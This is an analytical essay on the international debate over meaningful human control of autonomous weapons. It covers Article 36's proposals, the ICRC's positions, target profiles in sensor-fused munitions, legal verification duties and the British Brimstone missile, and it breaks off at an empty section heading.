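# Human control over existing weapons: when, where and how they are used, against whom, and with what effects

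## Human control over weapons and the question Article 36 put to governments

People control a weapon through the decisions and limits that determine what it strikes, when and where it strikes, how it operates and what damage it causes. With a rifle, one person exercises most of this control in a moment by picking a target and pulling the trigger. Other weapons already in service include ships' guns that can fire on an incoming missile by themselves, and sensor-fused munitions, which search a set area and strike the first object that matches a stored description. People control these weapons mainly by deciding beforehand what the sensors look for, how large the search area is and how long the weapon stays active.

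Since 2014 governments have argued in Geneva about how much control people must keep as weapons become more autonomous. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its review conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate new rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Early in the debate, the British organisation Article 36 suggested that governments start by explaining how they control the weapons they already have, which they could do without forecasting future technology.

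### The organisation and the treaty rule

Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded Article 36 in the UK in 2011, according to UIA's yearbook entry *Article 36*. They named it after article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prints the official text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010).

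The treaty rule requires governments to review new weapons, and each government does this internally. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* explains that the treaty prescribes no method for these reviews and that serving military lawyers conduct them in Britain. Few states are known to have a review procedure, according to the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*.

The organisation has no official role in those reviews. It is a non-profit group of "policy and advocacy experts", according to Article 36's *Who we are*, and its past funders include several governments, a British government arms-control centre and DeepMind. It was also a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so its papers argue for a position. But a government opposed to any ban could equally have disclosed most of the information the group asked for.

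### From a British pledge to two memos

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, in *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared this pledge with a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence. The note described a drone that searches a given area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting such a drone fire based on its own sensor data would be only "a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. The ministry expected this to be hard and thought it would probably require some form of artificial intelligence.

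The pledge and the note are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters, so a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing. It asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the term. This first version had three requirements: adequate information for the people responsible, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

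That November Article 36 gave CCW delegates a three-page memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. In it, Article 36 asked states to explain in detail how they ensured meaningful human control over the systems they already had or were developing. If states could not do that, it asked, on what basis could they make claims about the legality of weapons that did not yet exist?

Article 36 revised the memo for the CCW's expert meeting of May 2014. The revision, *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, opens with a claim that the first version lacks, that in current practice people expect human control over "when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects". Article 36 called this expectation implicit in existing international law, and cited no source for it. The memo's requests to governments concern whether armed forces meet the expectation.

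Article 36 dealt with the choice of target separately from the four, under a heading in the same memo on "proxy indicators", which are measurable features, such as heat or shape, that are taken to indicate a valid target. The separation makes sense for weapons that search for targets, because a commander can fix the exact time and place of an operation while a sensor still determines which object there gets hit. The memo also has a separate heading for time and place, but not for effects, which it discusses chiefly as something a commander has to be able to predict.

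Article 36 put four requests to the delegates:

- reaffirm that humans must exercise meaningful (or "sufficient", or "appropriate") control over the use of weapons;
- explain how they control existing systems, especially those they call automatic or semi-autonomous, and how that practice shapes their policy on future ones;
- explain how their national policies define human control or its equivalent;
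- support an explicit ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks.

Article 36 wanted governments first to accept that human control is required, without waiting for the disclosures, and then to work out the details from weapons they knew.

Article 36 started with known weapons because it worried that the meaning of "meaningful" control would otherwise change with the technology. Hypothetical future systems are a poor guide to what is acceptable, and so are manufacturers' and users' claims about what is feasible. If nobody writes down the present limits, each improvement in sensors or software becomes an argument for letting a weapon operate on its own over a wider area for longer. This reasoning assumes that the present limits are worth keeping, which Article 36 did not try to prove and which its own complaints about missing information partly undermine.

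### Why information is the core of control

Both memos give the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person would usually be described as "in the loop", since nothing fires without them and their press determines when the weapon fires. But they do not know what the weapon will hit, what is next to the target or how far the blast will reach, so they have no grounds for refusing to fire.

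A commander might launch a searching weapon into an area of desert where good, recent evidence indicates there are only enemy tanks. She neither sees nor chooses the tank it strikes, but she still controls the attack better than the person at the button does, because she can predict the likely result.

Under the test that Article 36 drew from this, those who plan or decide on an attack need enough information, and enough control over the weapon, to predict how it will operate and what effects it will have in that particular attack. The information has to cover the target, its surroundings and the weapon's physical effects. Without it, they cannot make the judgements that the law requires.

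Article 36 argued in a 2016 background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, that predictability depends more on how a technology interacts with its surroundings than on the technology alone. UNIDIR similarly said that a system that behaves predictably at sea or in the air may not do so in a city. It added that a predictable action can still have a surprising result. For example, a missile may work exactly as designed and hit something that no one knew was there.

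The 2016 paper sets out four key elements of meaningful human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The user must have accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Humans must judge and act in time, and timely intervention must be possible. Accountability must meet a certain standard and cover both the commander and the wider system that produces the weapon and the information.

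Article 36 set no threshold for any of these elements. It conceded that they do not settle how much information is enough, and it presented "meaningful", a word that some governments dispute, as a term for a standard still to be negotiated. It also conceded that complete predictability is unattainable, since commanders already accept some uncertainty about what their weapons will do. The elements can therefore guide questions about a weapon and its use, but they are not enough to determine whether the weapon is acceptable.

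### What counts as an attack, and which rules apply

People who call for human control do not always say what humans should control. UNIDIR found the phrase applied to weapon systems, their critical functions, and individual attacks. Article 36 chose attacks because the attack is the unit to which commanders apply international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Three rules of IHL matter most for the control of weapons.

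Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take, whenever feasible, to protect civilians: verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce the harm, giving warning, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

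All three rules depend on facts about a particular place at a particular time, and proportionality also requires a weighing that cannot be reduced to a formula. People have the legal duty to apply these rules. Article 36 objected to diplomats' common habit of asking whether a machine could "follow the law". A weapon programmed to strike a certain heat pattern runs a process, and a commander has to judge whether that process will produce a lawful result in the specific attack. The ICRC takes the same view in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse anyone from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a feasible alternative would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require that alternative.

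How large a single attack can be is less settled. For Article 36, a weapon that destroys six armoured vehicles after one launch could be carrying out one attack, if the vehicles form a group within a bounded area that the commander knows about. If the same vehicles were spread over a much wider area, at some point she would know too little to make a legal judgement, though the law gives no figure for where that happens. Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the concept of an attack until a commander could approve a whole operation based on its overall expected result, even though individual strikes within it were unlawful.

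The ICRC defines an attack differently, though it acknowledges that views vary. It counts each time the weapon selects and engages an object or person as a separate attack, and considers each attack to begin when a human activates the weapon. On that reading, engaging the six vehicles counts as six attacks, all of which began at launch.

The two readings differ on what may follow a single launch. Article 36 would not let a machine move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. The ICRC's reading allows one activation to start many attacks, but only if the commander has assessed in advance every strike that might occur across the whole area and period of operation, including foreseeable changes during that period. The ICRC concludes that a commander can do this only under strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings. In practice, both readings favour small and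 short operations.

### Autonomous weapons already in use

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement or a radar signature, that matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

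This definition does not require artificial intelligence or even much engineering. It covers mines, sensor-fused munitions, some loitering munitions (flying weapons that can wait over an area before they strike), the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles and the active protection systems that shield vehicles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. The ICRC also excludes decision support systems, the software that helps people find or assess targets but does not apply force.

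In a 2014 memo, Article 36 told delegates that no one had yet deployed "fully autonomous" weapons, but it also described sensor-fused munitions and the British Brimstone missile as operating autonomously once launched. Under the ICRC's definition, sensor-fused munitions are already autonomous weapons, so Article 36's request that governments explain control over existing weapons was partly a request to explain control over autonomous ones.

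The ICRC gives a general answer in the edition of its position paper posted in March 2026. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are inherently military. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

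The ICRC gives no figures for "most", "many" and "almost all", and it has some interest in describing the practice as settled because it wants a treaty that would turn much of it into law. But it also says that these limits do not work uniformly well, that an unintended person or object can still trigger a strike, and that militaries are now investing in weapons for a wider range of targets and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions.

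Mines fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, since the presence or contact of a person or vehicle sets them off with no further human decision, and the ICRC calls them unsophisticated autonomous weapons. They are an exception because armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons. The humanitarian consequences were bad enough that states first restricted mines and then, in 1997, agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

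## Control over what is attacked: target profiles

A gunner who fires an ordinary artillery shell at a tank chooses where the shell will land, and it explodes there whatever is at that spot. If she fires a sensor-fused shell instead, she chooses an area and a target description, and the munition strikes something in the area that fits the description. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, describes this as the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and applying force to a "what".

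A weapon's target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. The profile can be very simple. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above about 10 kg, and a typical anti-vehicle mine above about 150 kg. Some torpedoes respond to an acoustic signature, and some missile-defence systems to a radar signature. Target profiles use proxies such as weight, sound and heat because no sensor can measure whether something is a lawful target.

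Target profiles let armed forces hit a target without knowing exactly where it is, react faster than a person could, and sometimes use a smaller warhead because it goes off in the right place.

Choosing a specific target and relying on a target profile can both go wrong. Poor intelligence can lead a gunner to shell a farmhouse, but someone chose that spot and can be asked why. With a profile, no one has looked at the particular object that the weapon strikes. The engineers who wrote the profile may have finished years earlier, without knowing where it would be used.

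### How a sensor-fused weapon finds its target

BONUS is a 155 mm artillery shell from Sweden and France. Finland, Norway and the United States also have it, according to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*. The gunners choose the search area by aiming the gun and setting a time fuze. According to *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions*, Gerhardsson's 2002 talk to an arms-industry symposium, the shell releases two submunitions over that area. They slow down, stabilise and then fall at 45 metres per second while spinning 15 times per second. A laser measures each submunition's height, and the search begins at about 175 metres.

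The sensor points outwards at 30 degrees to the axis of spin, according to technical data from BAE Systems, so each turn sweeps a circle on the ground. The first circle is about 200 metres across. The submunition drops three metres with every turn, which shortens the circle's radius by about 1.7 metres, so the sensor traces a tight inward spiral over 32,000 square metres, or between four and five football pitches. At that rate of fall, the search takes about four seconds. KNDS's *BONUS Data sheet* (2024) gives 64,000 square metres for the complete shell, which is right only if its two submunitions' search areas do not overlap.

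During the spiral, the electronics compare the sensor readings with the stored profile. As soon as they match, the warhead fires a metal slug downwards at more than two kilometres per second. The submunition does not search for a better match or a more valuable target. If nothing matches, it destroys itself when it hits the ground or a timer runs out.

The German SMArt 155 works on the same principle but uses more kinds of sensor. Wich (2008) presented it for the manufacturer, Diehl, in *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions*. It combines an infrared sensor, a radar and a radiometer, which picks up natural millimetre-wave radiation. The search starts at 150 metres, covers about 35,000 square metres and again ends with the first detection. If nothing else has set it off, the munition self-destructs when its battery runs out.

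Australia, Greece and Switzerland also have SMArt 155, and the makers planned to restart production in 2024, according to Janes' *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024*. Diehl has since offered the same submunitions on a rocket that carries five of them up to 150 km, as Molinelli reported in *Diehl presents anti-armour and scatter-mine payload solutions for PULS* (2025).

According to Wich's slides, crews would be able to load new software into the submunitions of an earlier rocket version at the depot or on the launcher, so the target profile would no longer be set permanently at the factory. Article 36 accepted such changes between uses, provided that someone has approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it. It wanted to prohibit profiles that change while the weapon is operating, because the commander would have made her legal judgement about a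 different profile.

The CBU-105 is an American air-dropped bomb that releases canisters called BLU-108. Each canister holds four "Skeet" warheads, which "sense, classify, and engage" a target such as an armoured vehicle, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2015). The manufacturer, Textron, advertised two self-destruct modes and a timer that disarms any leftover warhead, according to Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians*. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the CBU-105, though the treaty exempts some munitions that carry only a few submunitions.

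These safety features did not always work in Yemen. In 2016 Human Rights Watch published evidence from two attacks in which canisters had reached the ground with warheads still attached. It also reported that the weapon had harmed civilians in at least two attacks. Self-destruction is for warheads that find no target. It does not protect a civilian vehicle that matches the target profile, because the warhead fires at the vehicle instead of self-destructing.

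### When the wrong object matches

Other vehicles in a war zone have warm engines, as armoured vehicles do. In its 2014 memo, Article 36 warned that a sensor-fused weapon could identify a tractor, a lorry or a school bus as a valid target from its heat signature. The weapon would be working as designed, because the vehicle would meet the conditions its makers had set for a target, even though nobody meant to attack it.

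Designers can reduce the overlap by making the profile narrower. A profile that requires heat, shape and a radar return together will exclude some objects that would match on heat alone. But it will also exclude some real targets, such as a tank with a cold engine or one under a tarpaulin. A military buyer will notice if a munition fails to attack tanks, but may not see wrong matches if the only vehicles on the test range are targets.

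Manufacturers have published little test data, and most of it concerns success against intended targets. Gerhardsson presented the results of a BONUS qualification test with 25 submunitions, all of which had targets within their search area. Nineteen detected a target, and 16 of those hit it. Three others destroyed themselves on the ground, and the remaining three produced a "false alarm". The slides do not define a false alarm, but they count it separately from detections and self-destructions, so it was probably a warhead that fired at something other than a target. If so, 3 of the 22 warheads that fired, or 14%, did so at the wrong thing.

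That is a small sample, and it gives no information about civilian vehicles. The same is true of the BONUS sensor trials in Djibouti in 2000. The team recorded five kinds of desert terrain and used the recordings to simulate how many shells it would take to destroy a given share of the enemy's vehicles. In sand desert it took 6 to 12 shells, depending on the type of target and the conditions. Diehl advertised SMArt as robust against decoys. This helps an army avoid wasting shells, but a decoy imitates a tank, so resistance to decoys is not evidence of whether the weapon would attack a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

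Article 36 complained in 2014 that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match these weapons' profiles, or what testing they had done to find out. The BONUS figures do not provide this information. In 2019 Article 36 wrote that adequate testing would have to let a commander know everything that can be expected to set off a strike, including objects that are not targets. She does not need the sensor's numerical thresholds. A manufacturer that tested a heat sensor only on armoured vehicles could not honestly tell her that the weapon attacks only armoured vehicles.

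Machine learning makes this harder because software trained on examples may respond to features that its developers cannot identify. The objects it mistakes for a tank may look nothing like one to a person, so testers have little basis for guessing which civilian objects to try.

Even a low error rate can be misleading if it isn't known what else is in the area. Suppose a hypothetical area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 40 civilian vehicles, and a sensor matches 90% of the armoured vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. On average, it will match 9 armoured vehicles and 2 civilian vehicles. If a munition strikes the first match it comes across, and is equally likely to come across any of the 11 first, it has a 2 in 11 (18%) chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

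The 18% depends on the traffic as much as on the sensor:

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Share of them that the sensor matches | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 5% | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 200 | 5% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 40 | 1% | 9 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 200 | 1% | 9 | 2 | 18% |

The last row matters most for claims about better technology. A sensor that makes a fifth as many mistakes does protect civilians if the army uses it in the same places as before. If the army responds by using it where there are five times as many civilian vehicles, the risk per strike is the same as it was with the old sensor.

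### Why a perfect sensor would not be enough

Even a sensor that identified every object without error would detect only what each object is, while in many cases the law depends on what people are doing with it.

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A hotel meets it by use while soldiers are staying there, and a bridge may meet it by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. When the soldiers leave, the hotel becomes a civilian object again, even though its shape and heat signature are the same as before.

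The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while the army uses it this way. A weapon that searches for this kind of vehicle could identify the model correctly and still kill a family fleeing in an identical one. An object can also be a military objective because of its purpose, which is even harder for a weapon to identify because it depends on what the enemy intends to do. By contrast, the profile of an enemy submarine is unlikely to fit a merchant ship, and a submarine's military status does not change from hour to hour. For these reasons, the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

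That restriction reduces the problem but does not remove it. A tank always contributes to military action by its nature, but the law also requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage at the time and that the strike be proportionate. A correct match with the target profile does not show that either requirement is met.

People are harder to profile than trucks because their legal protection can change within seconds. A soldier becomes protected when he surrenders or when wounds leave him defenceless. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise it and fire. There is also no agreed signal of surrender. Some states treat a white flag as one, but others, including the United States and Canada, treat it only as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may be lying still, gesturing incoherently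 or crawling towards the enemy for help.

A civilian's protection from attack can depend on motive. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own gain, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities and may lawfully be attacked while he does so. The theft looks the same in both cases, so better cameras would not help distinguish them.

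### Whether to exclude people as targets

The ICRC and Article 36 both want a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's main reasons are the difficulties just described. Someone who activates such a weapon does not know who will set it off and so cannot assess that person's status, and a general profile is unlikely to cover all the ways a person can be protected. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. It adds that large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could breach the ban on conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be none.

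Article 36 relies more on the moral argument that weapons which target people reduce them to a few measurements and kill them for having those measurements. It considers this dehumanising for soldiers as well as civilians, and wrong even if the weapons never made a mistake. It also worries about which measurements armies would choose. It recalls suggestions that the United States had presumed men of military age to be combatants when counting the victims of drone strikes, and asks what would prevent a designer from building the same assumption into a profile. Software trained on biased data could introduce the same assumption without anyone intending it.

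States have treated people differently from objects in earlier weapons bans. They banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC also argues that bans have worked best when states agreed to them before the weapons came into use, and that autonomous weapons currently attack objects rather than people.

One reply is that better technology could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. In 2019 Britain said at the talks in Geneva that new technology could improve commanders' understanding of a situation and provide smaller, more precise weapons for use in towns. Article 36 quotes this statement, which was about explosive weapons in populated areas, not machines that select people. The argument still has some force, because human soldiers also misidentify people, and a ban could rule out a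 future weapon that did so less often. But identifying uniforms more reliably would not prevent attacks on wounded soldiers.

A weapon might instead recognise things it should not attack, such as ambulances, and hold its fire. Article 36 accepts that this could work in a few controlled settings. For example, a ship's missile-defence gun could stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. On land, Article 36 sees more danger than benefit. The law requires people and objects to be presumed civilian in case of doubt, but a list of protected profiles would protect only those that match it. Many ambulances would not match their profile, especially at night or when covered in mud. Commanders might also rely on the feature to justify attacks in places they would otherwise avoid.

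Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the presumption of civilian status sets out what an attacker must do when the evidence is too weak, but does not require a human to apply it. In his view, a machine complies with the rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level. He also cites the lawyer Diego Mauri, who regards the difficulty of judging context as ultimately technological and thinks machine learning may overcome it. That forecast does not show that any existing weapon can recognise surrender.

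The moral argument also has a gap. A munition that strikes a tank on the basis of its heat and shape kills the crew without anyone having looked at them. Article 36 says it objects to profiles intended to identify people, not to every weapon that harms people. That draws a clear line for a treaty, but it does not explain why a soldier's dignity should depend on whether he is inside a vehicle. The ICRC's argument that a tank's status is fairly stable, unlike a person's, explains the line better, though technical progress is more likely to weaken it than the moral argument.

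One compromise would allow such weapons only where no civilians are present. Article 36 mentions this option and calls it weak. The restriction would deal with the danger to civilians but would not protect a soldier who is trying to surrender.

### Verifying a target that no one has chosen yet

For objects, too, someone has to check that the target is lawful. Verification is one of the precautions that attackers must take whenever feasible, and lawyers disagree about how anyone can do it before the weapon has selected its target. Sari divides the duty into four elements:

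- gathering information about the possible target and the situation around it;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding what the target is in law, which he calls legal characterisation;
- confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the earlier steps were about, which he calls individuation.

In a planned NATO operation, intelligence staff collect the information and check its quality, headquarters decides whether the target is lawful, and the attacking unit confirms just before the strike that it has identified the right object. Sari argues that the duty is complete only after this last step. Rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but the object a sensor detects may turn out to be a lorry. International appeals judges reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander. They rejected the character of a whole zone as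 a defence and examined who had been attacked in each incident.

Sari then applies the four elements to two arrangements modelled on real Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition that searches an area for the emissions of enemy air-defence radars. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with software that recognises targets. Normally the pilot assigns a target to each SPICE-250, but Sari imagines a more independent version that looks for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns.

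| Element | Harpy arrangement | Arrangement based on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar emissions | The weapon searches the area and detects possible targets |
| Assessing reliability | It compares each emission with a stored library | It compares each object with features it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch that both categories are lawful targets |
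| Individuation | It confirms one radar and strikes at once | It ranks the matches, chooses one, tracks it and confirms it before striking |

In both cases people set the legal category in advance and leave most of the remaining task to the machine. The SPICE-250 arrangement leaves more to it, because an object that resembles a self-propelled gun may be something else, whereas a hostile radar is identified by the same emission that puts it in the category. Whether the SPICE-250 identifies targets correctly therefore depends on how well its learned features match the legal category.

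Sari concludes that no one can complete the duty when activating either weapon, because there is not yet a particular radar or gun to confirm. The same applies to proportionality, because the expected harm depends on what is next to the particular target. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its information back and let a person decide, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, which current technology does not do well. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property may be at risk, which makes it less useful to an army.

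This directly challenges the ICRC's position that the user must assess every possible strike before activation and that machines must not make legal determinations. If both Sari's reading and the ICRC's rule are right, no autonomous weapon can be lawful, because a necessary part of verification would fall to a machine that is not allowed to perform it. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. Sari avoids it by rejecting the rule. In his view, nothing in the treaty prevents a machine from carrying out parts of the duty, or even all four elements in some circumstances, if it can meet the standard the law expects. If a person could feasibly do the checking with more confidence, the attacker must normally use that person, unless the delay would cause too great a military disadvantage.

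The ICRC's position can be defended well in simple cases. If a commander has good evidence that a stretch of desert holds only enemy tanks, as in the earlier example, finding out which tank the munition is about to strike would add nothing of legal importance. Sari himself also stresses that the duty is to do what is feasible, not to guarantee a result. For a BONUS shell that searches such an area for four seconds, a sound assessment before launch seems to be enough, even if Sari is right that the final confirmation formally comes later.

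The answer weakens as the search gets longer or the area busier, because what the commander knew at launch may no longer be true. The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that attackers must keep collecting information during the attack where feasible. It therefore also asks for human supervision and a way to stop the weapon.

The two positions lead to different results when the commander cannot predict what will match. The ICRC's position is easy to apply to the invented area with 10 armoured and 40 civilian vehicles. In its view, an attacker who can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes is launching an indiscriminate attack, and no error rate needs to be calculated. Sari's approach requires a judgement about whether the sensor is reliable enough, and states disagree on how much certainty is needed. Under Norway's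 manual, the test is whether a target is more likely than not to be lawful, so matches that are right 82% of the time would pass. France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, which is harder to reconcile with nearly one wrong match in five. Sari rejects any fixed threshold and would weigh the military advantage against the danger of a mistake.

His approach may fit the wording of the treaty better, but it needs reliable figures on how often a weapon matches the wrong object in conditions like those of the attack. Article 36 could not find such figures for sensor-fused weapons. A commander who follows the ICRC's approach needs to know whether there are civilian vehicles in the area, which she is more likely to be able to find out.

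## Control over where and when a weapon operates

An assessment of whether there are civilian vehicles in an area applies only within that area's boundaries and to the time when it was last observed. A commander who activates a weapon that searches for targets relies on what she knew at launch, and some of that may no longer be true when the weapon strikes. She can limit how much changes by keeping the area small and the weapon's operating time short.

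### Why area and duration belong together

A wider area contains more roads, buildings and people that the commander has to know about, and a longer period gives more of those people time to move. In its 2016 paper, Article 36 argued that in equally complex surroundings, widening the area or lengthening the period makes the outcome less predictable and so reduces human control. It added that the commander's aims can change after launch. If she sends a weapon to stop tanks from reaching a bridge, and her own side then blows up the bridge, destroying the tanks may gain her much less.

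The relevant period starts when the area was last reliably observed. A BONUS submunition searches for only about four seconds, but if the gunners fire using an hour-old drone image, their information is more than an hour old when the submunition strikes. In its 2014 memo, Article 36 therefore counted both the time between choosing the area and the attack, and the time the weapon spends searching.

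Delay can also force a commander to let a weapon search a larger area. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a policy brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, noted that some anti-ship missiles have ranges of more than 100 km, so the enemy ship will have moved by the time the missile arrives. The missile therefore has to search for it. If the flight takes six minutes and the ship can do 30 knots, the ship could be up to 5.6 km in any direction from where it was at launch, so the search area is a circle of nearly 100 square kilometres. If the flight takes twelve minutes, the circle covers nearly 400 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay.

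In April 2015 Article 36 told the CCW's expert meeting that a user loses control over the effects of a weapon that detects and engages targets as any of four factors increases:

- how long the weapon operates;
- how large an area it covers;
- how broad its proxy indicators are;
- how many people and objects in the surroundings match them.

The number of wrong matches is roughly the number of civilian objects the weapon examines multiplied by the share its sensor accepts. Area and duration affect how many objects it examines, and the breadth of the indicators affects the share it accepts. In theory, a better sensor can therefore make up for a wider area or a longer search. Article 36 set no limit for any of the four factors and gave no way to trade one off against another.

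### Brimstone

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that weighs about 50 kg, and a fast jet can carry a dozen. Its designers built it to attack massed formations of enemy armour, according to FlightGlobal (2008). They based it on an American missile, Hellfire, which needed someone to keep a laser pointed at the target until impact. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a missile that could find tanks without this help, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*.

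In *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, RAF squadron leader Mulholland (2006) described how the missile attacks. Before launch, it receives a target position, an attack mode and three distances: where to start searching, where to stop searching and where to self-destruct. It does not search until it reaches the first point. Then a 94 GHz radar in its nose sweeps the ground ahead, and the missile compares the returns with a stored target signature. If it finds a match, it tracks and strikes that object. Otherwise, it flies on to the self-destruct point and destroys itself.

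Marsh quotes an RAF publication that explains these settings. The starting point lets the missile fly safely over friendly forces, and crews can also set it to accept targets only inside a "designated box area", to avoid harming anything outside it. Article 36 repeated both points in its 2014 memo, and other sources support them. Mulholland's briefing includes the search distances, and the American think tank CSIS describes a pre-programmed search area, or "kill box", for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight.

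The attack mode determines how several missiles share the ground:

| Mode | Number of missiles | Where they search |
|---|---|---|
| Point | The crew chooses | All search the same area |
| Column | 3 or 6 | Each takes a different vehicle in the column, depending on the order of release |
| Area | 3 to 12 | Different search areas, based on the target position and the order of release |

In area mode, one aircraft can therefore cover much more ground than the search area of any single missile.

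In the RAF's evaluation trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit. As with BONUS, the hit count does not show how often the seeker would accept a civilian vehicle as a target.

Brimstone entered service in 2005, but the RAF did not use it in combat until 2009, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. By then it had a second seeker. Article 36's memo attributes this change to the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, which required a person to monitor each engagement until the missile hit. A missile that chose its own target was therefore unsuitable, so the Ministry of Defence ordered an urgent modification that let Brimstone follow a laser to a target a person had selected.

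Article 36 took this account from Marsh, who took it from Defense Media Network, so one magazine article is the only source for the rule's exact content. Official statements were vaguer. In 2008 the ministry told FlightGlobal that the work would make existing weapons "more suitable for the environment they're operating in". But the manufacturer, MBDA (2018), advertised the missile's operator-in-the-loop capability as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". Such rules were therefore probably a reason for the change, even if their wording is uncertain.

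Defense Media Network adds that a school bus full of children looks much the same on the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. This is consistent with the RAF's statement that the missile automatically rejects cars and buses, because a seeker set to find tanks would reject both the bus and the pickup. That setting makes the missile useless against insurgents in pickups, but if the RAF had changed the stored signature to include pickups, the missile might have accepted the bus as well. A smaller search box would not have helped much where both kinds of vehicle used the same road.

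The RAF kept the radar-only mode and first used it in combat over Libya in September 2011. NATO had found a large concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha. Tornado jets fired about two dozen missiles at them in a salvo, and the radar guided each missile to a separate target. The British government announced the attack in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011). All earlier missiles in Afghanistan and Libya had been fired singly, with laser guidance.

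Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The government thought the salvo had probably destroyed or badly damaged others, but had not finished assessing the damage. It had therefore not confirmed the results of about 16 missiles. Defense Media Network reports a success rate of 98% for the more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya, without explaining what counts as a success.

MBDA still offers the radar-only mode, listing fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once as one of the missile's three modes (MBDA, 2023). *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that experts believe Britain has supplied Ukraine with the first version, which uses only radar. Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at RUSI, said this version can find and destroy vehicles within the "target grid" that its operators assign. The RAF treated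 the same radar search as unsuitable for Afghanistan but suitable for Sebha, which suggests the choice depended on which other vehicles were likely to be nearby.

### What more traffic or a larger area does to the odds

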